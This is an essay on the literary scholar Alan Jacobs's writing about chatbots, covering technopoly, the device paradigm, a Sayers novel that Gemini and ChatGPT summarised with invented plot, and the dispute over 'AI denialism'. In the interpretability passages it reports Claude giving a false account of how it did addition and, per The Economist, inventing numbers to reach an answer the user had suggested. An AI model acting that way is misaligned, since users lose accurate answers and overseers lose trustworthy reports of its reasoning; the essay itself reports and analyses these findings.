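# Alan Jacobs on ChatGPT, Large Language Models and AI Hype

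## Who Alan Jacobs is and the ideas he brought to chatbots

Alan Jacobs is an American literary scholar and Christian essayist who has written about chatbots since late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to Baylor University's page *Alan Jacobs, Ph.D.*, he holds an endowed chair of Christian thought there and is Distinguished Professor of the Humanities in the Honors Program. He taught at Wheaton College in Illinois for twenty-nine years before moving to Baylor in 2013. His books include *The Narnian* (2005), about the imagination of C. S. Lewis, *The Pleasures of Reading in an Age of Distraction* (2011), *How to Think* (2017) and *The Year of Our Lord 1943* (2018), about Christian thinkers during the Second World War. Baylor also lists "Technologies of Reading, Writing and Research" among his interests. He is a contributing editor of The New Atlantis, a journal about technology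 and society, whose page *Alan Jacobs* mentions his retired blog, Text Patterns.

Jacobs publishes most of his commentary on chatbots on his personal blog, which he estimated in *against AI?* (2026) at about 2.2 million words. He chose to publish there on principle. In *From Tech Critique to Ways of Living*, a 2021 essay in The New Atlantis, he recalls arguing that people should leave the "walled gardens" of social media companies and tend the "digital commons" of the open web. By late 2025 he was not on any of the major social media platforms.

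A typical Jacobs post quotes a passage and adds a few sentences of reply. Some posts have no reply, such as *two quotations on what exists*, which sets a sex therapist's remarks about chatbots and neurotransmitters next to a line of Iris Murdoch's about love. His views therefore have to be pieced together from judgements he made over several years, which don't always agree. In *two summative thoughts about AI*, written after OpenAI's board briefly dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, he declared it "necessary to refuse any use of AI" wherever he had control. By 2026 he was using Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, several times a week for recipes, travel advice and tidying up transcripts of his dictated notes, and his post about this doesn't mention the earlier vow.

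He argues at greater length in three New Atlantis essays, all published before ChatGPT, and in a handful of long posts about teaching. The posts include *on technologies and trust* (July 2023), a public reply to Baylor's provost; *a word to my students* (2025); and *the plusses and minuses of Gioiatopia* (2025), about a proposal for ending AI cheating.

### What a chatbot is, and why he uses the word

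A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text. During training, it repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text, and an automatic procedure adjusts its billions of internal numbers to make the right continuation more probable. Developers then usually train it further so that it answers requests instead of continuing them. Soon after ChatGPT appeared, Jacobs quoted the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who pointed out that such training rewards plausible text, not true statements. False statements that a chatbot presents as fact are called hallucinations.

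Jacobs made the same point in *on technologies and trust*, where he called ChatGPT "a pattern-matching device, not a database". A lawyer who asks it for a precedent gets something that looks like one but may not be real. The description fits the ChatGPT of 2023 better than later chatbots, many of which can search the web. When Jacobs asked Claude and ChatGPT a question in 2025, both supplied links with their answers. Readers can check a link, but the program still composes the sentence around it by matching patterns.

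Jacobs prefers not to call any of this "AI". He tells his students that people in the humanities who talk about AI in education almost always mean "chat interfaces to large language models", that other kinds of machine learning hardly affect their work, and that whether any of it is intelligent is "up for debate". "Chatbot" is therefore his word for what a student opens, though he doesn't use it consistently, as the title *against AI?* shows. His longer substitute in the Gioiatopia post, "chatbot interfaces to machine-learning corpora", is less exact, because a corpus is a body of text and a person typing into a language model is not consulting its training text. Jacobs made this point himself when he wrote about databases.

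### Technopoly and the Powers

Neil Postman, an American critic of media and education, described a technopoly in *Technopoly: The Surrender of Culture to Technology* (1992) as a culture that takes its aims and authority from technology. Jacobs adopted the word but shifted the emphasis from the culture that surrenders to the people who rule it. In *After Technopoly* (2019), he defined technopoly as the nearly inescapable rule of everyday life "by those who make and deploy technology".

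He thought they ruled mainly through habit. Borrowing from the political philosopher Michael Oakeshott, he held that people learn most of their conduct as they learn a native language, by living among others who already behave that way. Argument does little to change conduct learned like this. Under technopoly, the people they learn from are no longer family and neighbours but "the celebrity strangers who populate our digital devices".

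Jacobs took up that difficulty in the 2021 essay, where he grouped Postman with Ivan Illich, Ursula Franklin and Albert Borgmann under the name "Standard Critique of Technology". By his account, they argue that powerful technologies come to dominate the people they should serve, and that people should instead choose tools that fit human ends, such as a table where a family gathers or a musical instrument that someone plays well. Jacobs thinks the critique is correct but admits that it has changed nothing. It appears in books, which few people read, and it has no answer to most people's tendency to choose whatever saves mental effort without cutting them off from their peers.

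Jacobs drew his own suggestion from Daoism, by way of the philosopher Yuk Hui. The *Tao Te Ching* describes a village that owns powerful tools but lets them collect dust because the villagers have no interest in them. Jacobs also recommended ridicule. Thomas More said that Satan, a proud spirit, cannot endure mockery, and Jacobs thought the same was true of "the slightly lesser Power we call technopoly". Much of the joking in his posts about chatbots reads like an attempt to follow that advice.

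Jacobs capitalises "Power" after the apostle Paul, who wrote that Christians wrestle "against principalities, against powers" and not against flesh and blood. Mere Orthodoxy's *New Gods and Old Demons* (2017) records that Jacobs was already working with the theologian Walter Wink's account of these Powers. Jacobs gave his own account in *Something Happened By Us* (2022), which begins with two men who joined the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. One apologised afterwards and wrote that "this is not who I am". The other, from jail, spoke of everything that had happened "to us, around us, and by us". Jacobs asks what would follow if the men were sincerely puzzled by what they had done, though most readers take such remarks for excuses.

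Jacobs calls his answer demon theory, though he rejects the popular picture of demons as wicked invisible creatures. He describes the demonic as "a networked realm" that works through people and machines. It possesses some people, leaving them no will in the matter, and oppresses others from outside, though they can still resist or at least want to. He called social media the best agents the Powers had yet acquired.

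ChatGPT appeared later that year, and Jacobs applied the idea to it. In 2023 he wrote that he did not want his students "owned and operated by those Powers". In *where hope lies* (late 2025) he quoted an article in The Atlantic about people who had handed much of their thinking to chatbots. One of them, the Australian educator James Bedford, was helping a woman recover an AirPod from between the seats of a train when he noticed that his first instinct was to ask ChatGPT how. He gave up AI for a month, enjoyed the clarity and then immediately started using it again. Jacobs responded with a saying from the Gospels, that this kind of spirit comes out only by prayer and fasting, and reprinted a paragraph of his 2022 essay.

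Ordinary habit would explain Bedford's relapse just as well, and it is hard to think of an observation that would decide between the two explanations. But Jacobs draws a practical conclusion from the demonology that doesn't depend on its theology, which is that if knowledge and willpower are too weak, another article about what people are doing to themselves will not help them. He says he would rather spend his limited time on his students, whose characters are still forming.

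### The device paradigm and Old Man Willow

Borgmann, a German-born philosopher who taught for five decades at the University of Montana, used ordinary household objects to explain how technology reshapes people. In *The Difference Between Things and Devices*, Borgmann (1984) compared a wood-burning stove with central heating. The stove warmed the house, gave it a centre and gave the family tasks: the father cut logs, the mother got the fire going and the children kept it fed. Central heating supplies only warmth, and its machinery works out of sight without requiring anyone's skill, strength or attention.

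Borgmann calls the stove a "thing" and the heating plant a "device". A device's "commodity" is what it delivers, in this case warmth. Engineers can replace the machinery completely and the owner won't mind, as long as the commodity keeps coming and gets easier to have. The drawback of this device paradigm is that people stop using their skills, and skill, according to Borgmann, "molds the person and gives the person character".

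Chatbots fit the pattern closely. The commodity is finished prose, and users no longer have to do the reading, sorting and rephrasing that used to come with it. Borgmann observed in 1984 that "friendly" computers were a sign of how wide the gap had grown between a function everyone could use and machinery almost no one understood. With language models, even the builders don't fully understand the machinery. In an update to *the irrelevance of thinking*, Jacobs quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who concedes that nobody knows precisely why a model chooses certain words over others.

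One can accept all of this and still use devices. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Albert Borgmann (1937-2023)*, Borgmann wanted to cut back on them, and he separated bad burdens, such as dying of cholera, from good ones, such as the effort of cooking a meal for friends. Jacobs's habit of asking Claude for a limoncello recipe is easily acceptable by that standard, because he still has to make the limoncello.

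Jacobs applies the device paradigm in *towards Old Man Willow* (late 2025). He retells a story from the musician Brian Eno's October interview on The Ezra Klein Show, *A Breath of Fresh Air With Brian Eno*. Eno once urged Yamaha's engineers to make a synthesizer easier to program. They answered that the work wasn't worthwhile, because nobody programmed it and people used the preset sounds. Jacobs argues that the player's fingers serve the synthesizer by sounding its presets, as a thumb serves TikTok by scrolling it. "The human being is a means to the device's end," he writes, and he thinks this is where the device paradigm ultimately leads.

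The claim that a technology uses its user goes well beyond the example of the stove. The owner of a boiler loses some skills and some company, but it would be odd to say that the boiler uses him. The claim is closer to Martin Heidegger's example of a forester, which Jacobs had discussed in 2021. The forester walks the same paths as his grandfather, but he has become another resource for the paper industry.

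To explain how people end up in this position, Jacobs turns to *The Fellowship of the Ring*. As Tolkien's hobbits cross the Old Forest, the place they most want to avoid is the valley of the river Withywindle, but the terrain keeps steering them toward it until they are too tired to resist. In the valley a malevolent tree, Old Man Willow, draws them in among its roots. Jacobs thinks social media and chatbots work on people the same way, by making one direction easier at every step, and that technology companies press AI on unwilling customers because they expect them to give in eventually. His remedy is the one he found in the Daoist village. He says that, unlike the hobbits, he has no good reason to enter the forest. When the journalist Charlie Warzel described a daily deluge of AI-made rubbish, under a headline to the effect that this was just the internet now, Jacobs replied that he was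 online every day and had seen none of it.

A friend wrote to disagree, apparently having read the post as a rebuke to people who like presets, and Jacobs added part of his reply as an update. He explained that Eno had nothing against presets and only wanted players to have a real alternative. Jacobs argued that a default is fine until it becomes the only option, as he says has happened with Instagram's algorithmic timeline and the Notes feed on Substack's homepage. He granted that one badly designed synthesizer does little harm, since a musician can usually buy another. He concluded that Eno's point was "a criticism of the makers of technologies" and not of their users.

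The clarification works better for Instagram than for chatbots. A chatbot will attempt almost any request, so its users have plenty of options. Jacobs used Claude to help write a script that converts the files from his voice recorder and loads them into Apple's Voice Memos, which is similar to what Eno wanted from Yamaha. Ease draws people down the slope here, and no added setting would remove that ease. His complaint about missing choices applies more directly to companies that add AI features to products whose users never asked for them.

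Blaming the makers is also hard to reconcile with the demonology. In 2022 Jacobs, following Michel Foucault, wrote that the human agents of this kind of power are not responsible for it "in any meaningful way", and in 2019 he had described chief executives as no less enthralled by technopoly than their customers. In the Old Man Willow post, however, he holds that the makers could and should have chosen differently. He does not reconcile the two views, but he mostly relies on the second in his posts about the AI companies.

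### Main texts, 2022 to 2026

The tag pages where Jacobs collects his posts do not show dates, so most of these dates come from events and screenshots in the posts.

- Late 2022: *words: bashed*, against the prediction that writers will leave their phrasing to machines.
- 31 July 2023: *on technologies and trust*, the reply to Baylor's provost.
- Late 2023 or 2024: *two summative thoughts about AI*, with the vow to refuse it.
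- September 2024: *summary judgment*, in which he asks two chatbots to summarise a detective novel.
- 2025: *a word to my students*, on chatbots and coursework, and *the plusses and minuses of Gioiatopia*, on what it would cost universities to prevent cheating.
- About August 2025: *denialism and its counterfeits*, a reply to the political writer Yascha Mounk.
- Late 2025: *towards Old Man Willow* and *where hope lies*.
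- 2026: *against AI?*, on his own use of Claude.

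## What chatbots do with language: a detective novel summarised wrongly

In September 2024 Jacobs wondered what would happen if some of his first-year students fell behind in Dorothy L. Sayers's detective novel *The Nine Tailors* (1934) and asked a chatbot for help. In *summary judgment* he describes asking ChatGPT and Google's Gemini to summarise the book. In the novel, a stranger's body turns up in somebody else's grave in the village of Fenchurch St Paul. The "tailors" of the title are strokes of a church bell, and nine of them announce a man's death.

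Gemini's summary correctly named the village, the detective Lord Peter Wimsey and his valet Bunter, but almost everything else was wrong. It made the victim a vicar named Clement Dimmock, who had been studying a bell with nine tails. The novel has no such vicar or bell. The summary also included a mischievous boy called Basil, a jealous rival called Dr Fell and a mysterious stranger called Colonel Mustard. Fell is another novelist's detective, and Mustard is a suspect in the board game Clue. Harriet Vane, whom Wimsey loves in other Sayers novels, appeared as the vicar's supposed mistress.

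When Jacobs objected, Gemini produced an apology and a guess that the summary described a different Sayers novel, "likely Gaudy Night". Jacobs replies that *Gaudy Night* has nothing to do with it. That overstates it slightly, since Vane is the heroine of that book, but a plot in which Wimsey has to clear her name is closer to *Strong Poison*. Gemini's "corrected" summary began with the same dead vicar and nine-tailed bell, and Jacobs stopped it there.

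ChatGPT did much better, and a student would have had more trouble spotting its mistakes. Its summary included the unidentified body in a recently dead woman's grave, the missing emeralds and the thief, Deacon. But it wrongly named the woman as Mrs Wilbraham, while also saying that her husband was Sir Henry Thorpe. Jacobs thought this should have revealed the error, because the dead woman is Thorpe's wife. Deacon stole the emeralds from Mrs Wilbraham, but ChatGPT made her his accomplice. It also said that a coffin was moved to another graveyard, which never happens in the novel.

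One prompt to each of two chatbots isn't enough to establish an error rate. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so a second attempt might have come out better or worse, and Jacobs doesn't say which versions he used. The test does show that in 2024 a free and famous product could answer an ordinary student's request with a made-up plot. Students are most likely to make such a request when they haven't read the book, which also leaves them least able to notice the error.

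Nothing in the post suggests that Jacobs gave either chatbot the text of the novel. Both had to rely on whatever they had learned in training about a ninety-year-old detective story, so he was testing recall more than the ability to summarise. That difference matters for what he later said about chatbots.

### Simulation, shortcuts and conduits

Jacobs gave his fullest account of what these systems do in *the irrelevance of thinking* (2025), a reply to the British writer Mary Harrington. Harrington had described AI as a set of prediction tools and, borrowing a phrase from the media theorist Marshall McLuhan, as one of the "extensions of man". On this view a language model extends thinking as a wheel extends the foot. Jacobs argued instead that language models carry out "the simulation and commodification of the palpable products of cognition", meaning the words, images and sounds that remain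 when somebody has finished thinking. Companies notice that people value these products, build machines that make similar ones, and sell the results. Jacobs added that this doesn't mean that the models are evil or the selling is wrong, "only that thinking itself is irrelevant to the whole business".

Jacobs's argument is plausible as an account of what the companies sell, and the Sayers test illustrates it well. People who summarise a novel have normally read it, remembered it and decided what matters, whereas Gemini produced its summary without reading the book. The argument is weaker as an account of what goes on inside the machine. An examiner who marks only the final answers still gives candidates a reason to think, and training that rewards only output could likewise produce something that resembles thinking as the model generates that output.

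Jacobs later added two updates to the post. The first is Amodei's admission that even the people who build these models don't understand how they work. This supports Jacobs less than he may have supposed, because in the same passage Amodei writes that the numbers inside a model are "somehow computing important cognitive tasks", which is nearly the opposite of Jacobs's view. And if nobody knows how a model produces its words, then Jacobs doesn't know that it produces them without thinking.

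The second update links to two essays by Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, which Jacobs says are about what language models do instead of thinking. He liked the idea of a "bag of heuristics", meaning a large collection of separate shortcuts that each work in some situations, rather than one coherent picture of the world. This helps his case more, because a system built from shortcuts could get most of a plot right and still name the wrong woman as Sir Henry Thorpe's wife. But people use shortcuts too, so the idea alone doesn't show that language models don't think.

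Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer, have tested some of this directly. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced the internal activity of one version of Claude. When they asked it for the capital of the state containing Dallas, activity representing Texas appeared first and led to Austin. The researchers then replaced that activity with activity representing California, and the answer changed to Sacramento. When Claude added two numbers, one pathway estimated the approximate sum while another worked out the last digit. But when asked how it had done the addition, Claude described carrying the one, the method taught in school, instead of these two pathways.

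The Dallas result counts against Jacobs, because an intermediate step that never appeared in the output helped to produce the answer. The addition result looks like Mitchell's bag of heuristics, and also shows a model giving a plausible account of reasoning it did not carry out. Lindsey and colleagues also found that, in the model they studied, declining to answer was the default response to a factual question, and activity marking a name as familiar switched that default off. A name can be familiar enough to do this even when the model has few facts to go with it. This may have happened in the Sayers test with a famous title like *The Nine Tailors*, though nobody traced Gemini's answer.

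Jacobs read about some of these findings in The Economist, which he quoted in *two quotations from The Economist on AI*. The magazine reported that Claude made up numbers when given a mathematics problem beyond its ability, and that if the user suggested an answer, it picked numbers that led to it. Jacobs put this beside an Economist report from a few days earlier about the researcher Thomas Costello, who believes chatbots can talk people out of disinformation where humans fail because chatbots stay rational and don't let emotion take over. Jacobs found it comical that so many researchers act as though the "bullshitting" didn't exist. He concluded that language models are only "conduits" of the reason, unreason and emotion in the human writing they learned from, and are neither rational nor emotional themselves.

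The image of a conduit suits Costello's chatbots, whose counter-arguments presumably came from things people had written, but not Gemini's summary, because a conduit delivers what somebody put in and no one had put in a story about Wimsey and Colonel Mustard. The pieces came from human authors, but the combination was new. Jacobs rather enjoyed it, and imagined a series called *The Wimsey-Mustard Papers*. He illustrated the post with a picture of the two men made by DALL·E, OpenAI's image generator.

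### Writing, making and judging

Jacobs's objection to machine-made prose predates these arguments about mechanism and doesn't depend on them. In late 2022 the economics writer Noah Smith and a pseudonymous co-author, roon, argued that AI would take over some of the tasks in people's jobs without replacing the people. They compared writers to metalworkers, who once bashed metal by hand and later directed machines that bashed much more of it. In *words: bashed*, Jacobs objected that this comparison assumes that metalwork is mere bashing, with none of the satisfactions of a craft, that overseeing a machine is better than doing the work oneself, and that more bashed metal is better than less.

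Jacobs then rewrote the passage as if from the year 2322, describing writers who used to bash characters on keyboards. The joke was close to what Smith and roon meant. They thought much of nonfiction writing consists of finding new ways to phrase sentences, and that software would take over this "boring part". Smith expected to type a list of bullet points and have a machine turn each one into a sentence or paragraph in his own style. Jacobs said this picture of writing's future came from someone "who quite obviously doesn't like to write".

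Smith's plan works if writers know what they want to say before they find the words, but Jacobs thinks the struggle for the words is part of working out what to say. A writer may, for example, abandon a claim after finding no honest way to state it. Jacobs also asked why Smith's publishers would keep paying Smith once the machine could write like him. Smith and roon had said that people would go on being creative "for fun instead of for money". Jacobs replied that people who are working hard to make a living have little time for that, so Smith and roon are assuming a world without scarcity.

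Jacobs knows that some writing doesn't involve that struggle. The novelist and critic Cory Doctorow had reported that everyone in a professor friend's department was using ChatGPT to write letters of reference. Jacobs guessed in *mechanical writing* that competent writers turn to a chatbot when they have to write something that readers expect to be formulaic, where a vivid style would be useless or unwelcome. Doctorow saw a loss in this, because a letter that takes a few seconds no longer shows that somebody thought the student worth an hour's work.

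Knowing how a text came about can therefore change what it is worth. Jacobs and John Gruber, who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, disagreed about this. Gruber had argued that people who like a picture or a song less once they learn which tools produced it are no longer judging the art. He compared them to someone who stops liking a film after learning that its special effects were digital. Jacobs called this nonsense in *judgment day*. Whenever he visits the British Museum, he goes straight to a sixteenth-century Dutch miniature altarpiece, and he says that if he learned it was 3D-printed rather than carved by hand, his experience of it would change, "and rightly so". He likewise reads an essay differently depending on whether a student struggled to write it or ChatGPT generated it.

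The altarpiece is the better example. Carving something so small by hand is an achievement, and admiring the carving includes admiring the achievement. The student essay is a less clear example because a teacher reads it partly to learn about the student, so one could agree with Gruber about art and still refuse to give a student credit for ChatGPT's work. Jacobs also points to Borges's story "Pierre Menard, Author of the *Quixote*", in which a modern Frenchman composes passages identical to Cervantes's and the narrator finds them far richer. The story is a good test case, though Borges is also making fun of the narrator.

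Readers can judge a text by how it was made only if they know how it was made. In *human voices* Jacobs considers what happens when they can't tell or have stopped caring. His friend Richard Gibson had argued that chatbots will always need people to keep adding good new writing to the material they draw on. Jacobs thought this at least partly right but could imagine an exception. Programmers were complaining that chatbots wrote bloated, ugly code. People who learned to program with chatbots might never find out what elegant code looks like, and so would never miss it.

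Jacobs took the general idea from the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, a critic of the big technology companies. In the Turing test, a machine passes if people who converse with it take it for human. Lanier observed that the test "cuts both ways", since a machine may also pass because people have lowered their standards. Jacobs thinks automated phone lines, and human staff who read from scripts, have already prepared people for this. His best example is young singers who imitate the sound of Autotune, the pitch-correction software, because they think that is what singing sounds like.

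If Jacobs is right, a survey that found readers satisfied with machine prose would prove very little, because they might be satisfied only because their standards had fallen. That makes the worry hard to test, but the Autotune case shows that it is plausible. Standards can also rise. In *faster*, a later post about the song generator Suno, Jacobs endorses the musician Adam Neely's prediction that people will still want live music and may value it more as machine-made recordings multiply.

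### From "mind donation" to Claude

In 2025 the New York Times published a conversation between two technology journalists, Kevin Roose and Casey Newton. Roose called hallucinations "basically a skill issue" that practice can overcome. Newton said he used language models to check his columns for mistakes and to find where a 200-page court ruling mentions a particular piece of evidence, which he would then verify himself. In *mind donation*, one of his harshest posts, Jacobs replied that he would never read Newton again. He asked how Newton could know that an error the chatbot found was real, and pointed out that computers already have a command for searching a document. He wrote that every bot he had used "absolutely sucks at summarizing text", getting some things right and others catastrophically wrong.

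Jacobs had a point about checking. In *due diligence*, from August 2025, he described an expert report filed on behalf of NetChoice, a coalition of internet companies, in a case about a Louisiana law. The state attorney general's office found that none of the report's 12 quotations or the 17 articles in its reference list existed. But the procedure Newton described was safer than the one that produced that report. A search command finds only the words one types, whereas a chatbot can find a passage that makes the point in other words, and reading one passage takes much less time than reading 200 pages. The weakness in Newton's method is that the user can't tell from checking that passage whether the chatbot missed others.

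Jacobs also mocked Newton for wanting to see data on Amodei's claim that chatbots hallucinate less than people do, "as if there could be genuine 'data' on that question". Comparing models with people is difficult, but testers can compare models with one another. The independent firm Artificial Analysis publishes what it calls a hallucination rate, based on a test of factual questions. The rate measures how often a model guessed instead of declining, among the questions it did not answer correctly.

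A hallucination rate of 50% means that a model gave false answers to half of the questions it didn't answer correctly and declined the rest. A model that answers 90 questions out of 100 correctly, gets five wrong and declines the other five has a rate of 50%, though only five of its answers are false. The rate describes what a model does when it lacks the answer, as Gemini did when it produced Colonel Mustard. It is weak evidence of how well a model summarises a document that the user has supplied.

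Jacobs had begun giving Claude this kind of task. He published *against AI?* on 30 March 2026 in response to a campaign by the English writer Paul Kingsnorth. Kingsnorth asks writers to pledge not to use AI in their work, not to support writers who do, and to support those whose work is entirely human-made. Jacobs thought he probably met the first pledge, depending on what counts as his work. He dictates ideas into a voice recorder, pastes the transcripts into Claude, and asks it to add punctuation, remove repetitions and filler sounds, and otherwise leave the text alone. He admitted that this broke the letter of the pledge and said he was "okay with that".

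Jacobs had also uploaded six years of journals, totalling 312,818 words, which record his ideas rather than his private life. He asked Claude for the main themes and for ideas that had never obviously led to anything. Claude reported that his most durable theme was whether to keep using an iPad, a question he had been calling pointless since 2021. The piece he had most often told himself to write but never written was a theology of culture based on John Ruskin's *The Seven Lamps of Architecture*. Jacobs found the results "very interesting and very helpful", but said he hadn't written the Ruskin book because nobody else in the world would want to read it.

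Less than a year separates this from "mind donation". Better models may partly explain the change, since Jacobs had condemned the chatbots' summaries only "until the bots get better at this". But he doesn't mention any improvement or report trying *The Nine Tailors* again. He may simply have settled on the chatbot that served him best. Shortly before *against AI?* he had asked Claude and Gemini to graph a century of cinema and church attendance, and he responded to Gemini's result with "Gemini, you're drunk." In 2025, when he asked three chatbots why they never proclaim that Jesus is Lord, he had already preferred Claude's answer.

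The change of task probably explains more. Claude was given the journals, whereas Gemini apparently had to summarise a novel from memory. Jacobs had also written the journals himself, so he could recognise a false theme at once, which a student who hadn't read Sayers could not do. But even he would have trouble noticing a theme that Claude had left out, unless he reread all six years of entries.

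Jacobs seems to have changed his mind about one thing, although he doesn't say so. Asking Claude what recurs in 312,818 words is much like Newton's asking where a ruling mentions some evidence. The search command would have found every "iPad" in the journals, but Jacobs would first have had to suspect that the iPad was worth looking for. The exercise also fits Harrington's description better than Jacobs's, because Claude helped him see a pattern in his thinking, which is a fair example of extending cognition.

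Jacobs's view of writing hasn't changed since 2022. He still rejects Smith's idea of supplying the points and letting a machine find the words, though he lets one clean up his commas. In *update on my use of Claude*, apparently written later, he says he has bought a year's subscription, which he won't renew without strong reasons, and insists that no language model will ever write "so much as one word" for him. But he was delighted when Claude spent about ninety minutes sorting and renaming some 1,400 PDFs, reading many of them to identify the author. To avoid thinking of the program as an all-knowing counsellor, he pictures his older cousin Claude Basenburg of Cullman, Alabama, in overalls and chewing tobacco.

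Kingsnorth would probably not accept this way of sorting good uses from bad. His *Writers Against AI* begins with McLuhan's remark that to think of any media that it is "how they are used that counts" is "the numb stance of ...". Jacobs had come close to McLuhan's position when he warned his readers about Old Man Willow. He now uses Claude anyway, on the understanding that he can choose what he uses it for.

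## Boosters, doomers and the companies: the dispute over "denialism"

People who make very large predictions about AI tend to be either boosters, who expect enormous benefits, or doomers, who think it may destroy or permanently disempower humanity. Jacobs is neither. In the summer of 2025, he wrote *denialism and its counterfeits* to object to the political writer Yascha Mounk's use of the term "AI denialists" for people who doubt such predictions.

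In *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, Mounk compares the arrival of AI with the Industrial Revolution, and calls the comparison conservative. He thinks AI could end material scarcity or make the human race obsolete, so he is something of a booster and a doomer at once. He is annoyed that respected publications don't seem to notice. His main example is the New Yorker writer Jia Tolentino, who called AI "frankly gross" and admitted that she had never used ChatGPT.

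Mounk finds three claims in this kind of journalism. The first is that chatbots are incompetent, which he thinks anyone who has used them knows to be false. He grants that they invent quotations when he asks them to find one he half remembers, but says they also translate, write code and diagnose illnesses. The second is that a chatbot is only a "stochastic parrot", a phrase from a 2021 paper for a program that strings words together by probability without understanding them. Mounk answers that a machine that does in moments what took skilled people weeks will change the world however it works. The third is that AI won't matter much to the economy. He replies that firms must reorganise before a new technology makes them more productive, and that regulation and professional interests slow this down in fields such as medicine.

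Mounk is more careful about jobs than his title suggests. Earlier technologies destroyed some kinds of work and created others, and he says it is "at best an open question" whether this will happen again. But by the end of the essay he urges readers to "grapple with the inevitable".

Jacobs begins with the origin of the word "denialism". A climate denialist refuses to accept a long record of rising temperatures that he can't refute. Nobody has a record of what AI will do, so people who doubt Mounk's forecast have nothing to deny, even if their doubts "turn out to be unfounded". Jacobs argues that anyone who calls such doubts denialism is treating a prediction as if it had already come true. He also dislikes Mounk's closing list of things that people failed to see coming, such as the threat from far-right demagogues. He replies that people have often expected the most dramatic outcome and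 been wrong, as when they thought in 1963 that nuclear war was unavoidable.

The argument works against Mounk's claims about the economy, which are mostly forecasts. It doesn't address his complaint about people who call chatbots incompetent, because what chatbots can already do is documented. That complaint could also apply to Jacobs, who came close to calling chatbots incompetent when he criticized their summaries, and close to calling them stochastic parrots when he described ChatGPT as a pattern-matching device.

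The comparison with climate is also weaker than Jacobs suggests. People use "denialist" for those who accept past warming but reject forecasts of more, and Mounk could argue that several years of improvement in language models are evidence comparable to the temperature record. But the physics of greenhouse gases gives scientists a reason to expect further warming, while in 2025 nobody had an equally good theory of how far language models would improve.

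Jacobs had found Mounk's essay through the essayist Freddie deBoer, who answered it more aggressively. In *The Rage of the AI Guy*, deBoer argues that people in every age are tempted to think they live at the turning point of history. He recalls that experts expected the Human Genome Project to transform human life, but its results were disappointing. The best bet anyone can make, he says, is that tomorrow will be more or less like today. He also wrote that language models don't reason at all and that hallucinations were getting worse as models grew more powerful. Jacobs didn't commit himself to any of these claims, which made his position much easier to defend a year later.

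The dispute over the word continued in Mind Matters' *Heavens! Are You an AI Denialist?* (2026), which attacked Louis Rosenberg, the head of Unanimous AI, for an essay on "the rise of AI denialism". The article argued that the label makes critics sound mentally disordered and lets the person using it avoid answering them.

### What Jacobs said nobody knew

Jacobs listed several things that nobody knew in 2025, some of which are now known. He said the models' improvement might slow, and that some problems might prove insoluble without new methods. Improvement did not slow. In August 2026, OpenAI's *When progress requires pacing* described AI capabilities as accelerating. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?*, questioned much of what Google had claimed for its AI agents but accepted the mounting evidence that agents can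 work on some tasks for very long periods without getting stuck.

None of this undermines Jacobs's argument about the word "denialism". He had said only that a slowdown was possible, and a doubt that was reasonable in 2025 doesn't become denial because events went the other way. But anyone who still maintains in December 2026 that chatbots can't do useful work is disputing a record, and "denialist" would fit that person fairly well.

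Jacobs also said that nobody knew whether hallucinations would become less common. The answer depends on the model. In autumn 2026, Artificial Analysis measured hallucination rates from 4% to 59% among leading models.

He thought Congress was unlikely to pass legislation but that a European law might provide a template. The European Union had in fact adopted its AI Act in 2024. He has been right about Congress so far. In early December 2026, the publication Transformer counted three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, none of which had become law.

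Jacobs said he would bet on only one prediction, that there would be serious and widespread hacking, to which AI companies would be at least as vulnerable as other technology firms. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, names a security incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as one of two events behind a wave of public alarm that September. The other was the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The bet is still open, because one incident doesn't amount to widespread hacking and Jacobs set no deadline beyond "the not-too-distant future". He pictured AI companies among the victims, but by August 2026 OpenAI was slowing some of its training partly because it expected its own future models to be increasingly good at cybersecurity work.

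### Normal technology

Jacobs was less cautious about the future in July 2023, two years before he answered Mounk. In *on technologies and trust*, he quoted deBoer's view that predictions of utopia and of apocalypse are "superficially opposed but deeply complementary". DeBoer thought the real dispute was between people who make either prediction and people who regard AI as a tool, like a washing machine or a broom, that may still change the economy a good deal. Jacobs agreed and concluded that AI would neither save nor destroy the world. By the standard he later applied to Mounk, he had no grounds for being so sure of that prediction.

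He found a fuller statement of the middle position in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed societies but remained tools. They offer the phrase as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat AI. They also argue that people can stay in control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

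Jacobs called this "a helpful framing indeed" in *normalizing*, written around the end of 2025. He mainly took from it that history is still a guide. "Normal isn't good," he wrote, because many normal things are very bad, but normal things follow established patterns, so people can use their experience to cope with them. This proviso allows someone to think AI is normal and still want no part of it, which leaves room for critics such as Audrey Watters, who writes about educational technology and whose November 2026 talk was titled *Refusing "Normal Technology"*.

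Jacobs applies the idea beyond AI. In *a slightly embarrassed announcement*, written after the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, he said that cultural change is almost never sudden. He thought the surest sign that the old disputes are still in place is people shouting "This changes everything!" That is a sensible rule for news events, most of which change very little. It is less useful for judging new technologies, because people most need to recognise the few that matter as much as electricity.

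Narayanan and Kapoor have carefully qualified their view. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) explained that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) told a machine learning conference in July that the framework holds "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. He thought people should take that possibility seriously, though he didn't believe any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, called advanced AI "transformative" and argued that its effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on technical progress.

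Lee Vinsel (2026) agrees with them on that point in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, saying that people are taking up generative AI in "the most normal way imaginable". In *AI is not normal technology*, a contributor to the forum LessWrong suspects that the original essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true.

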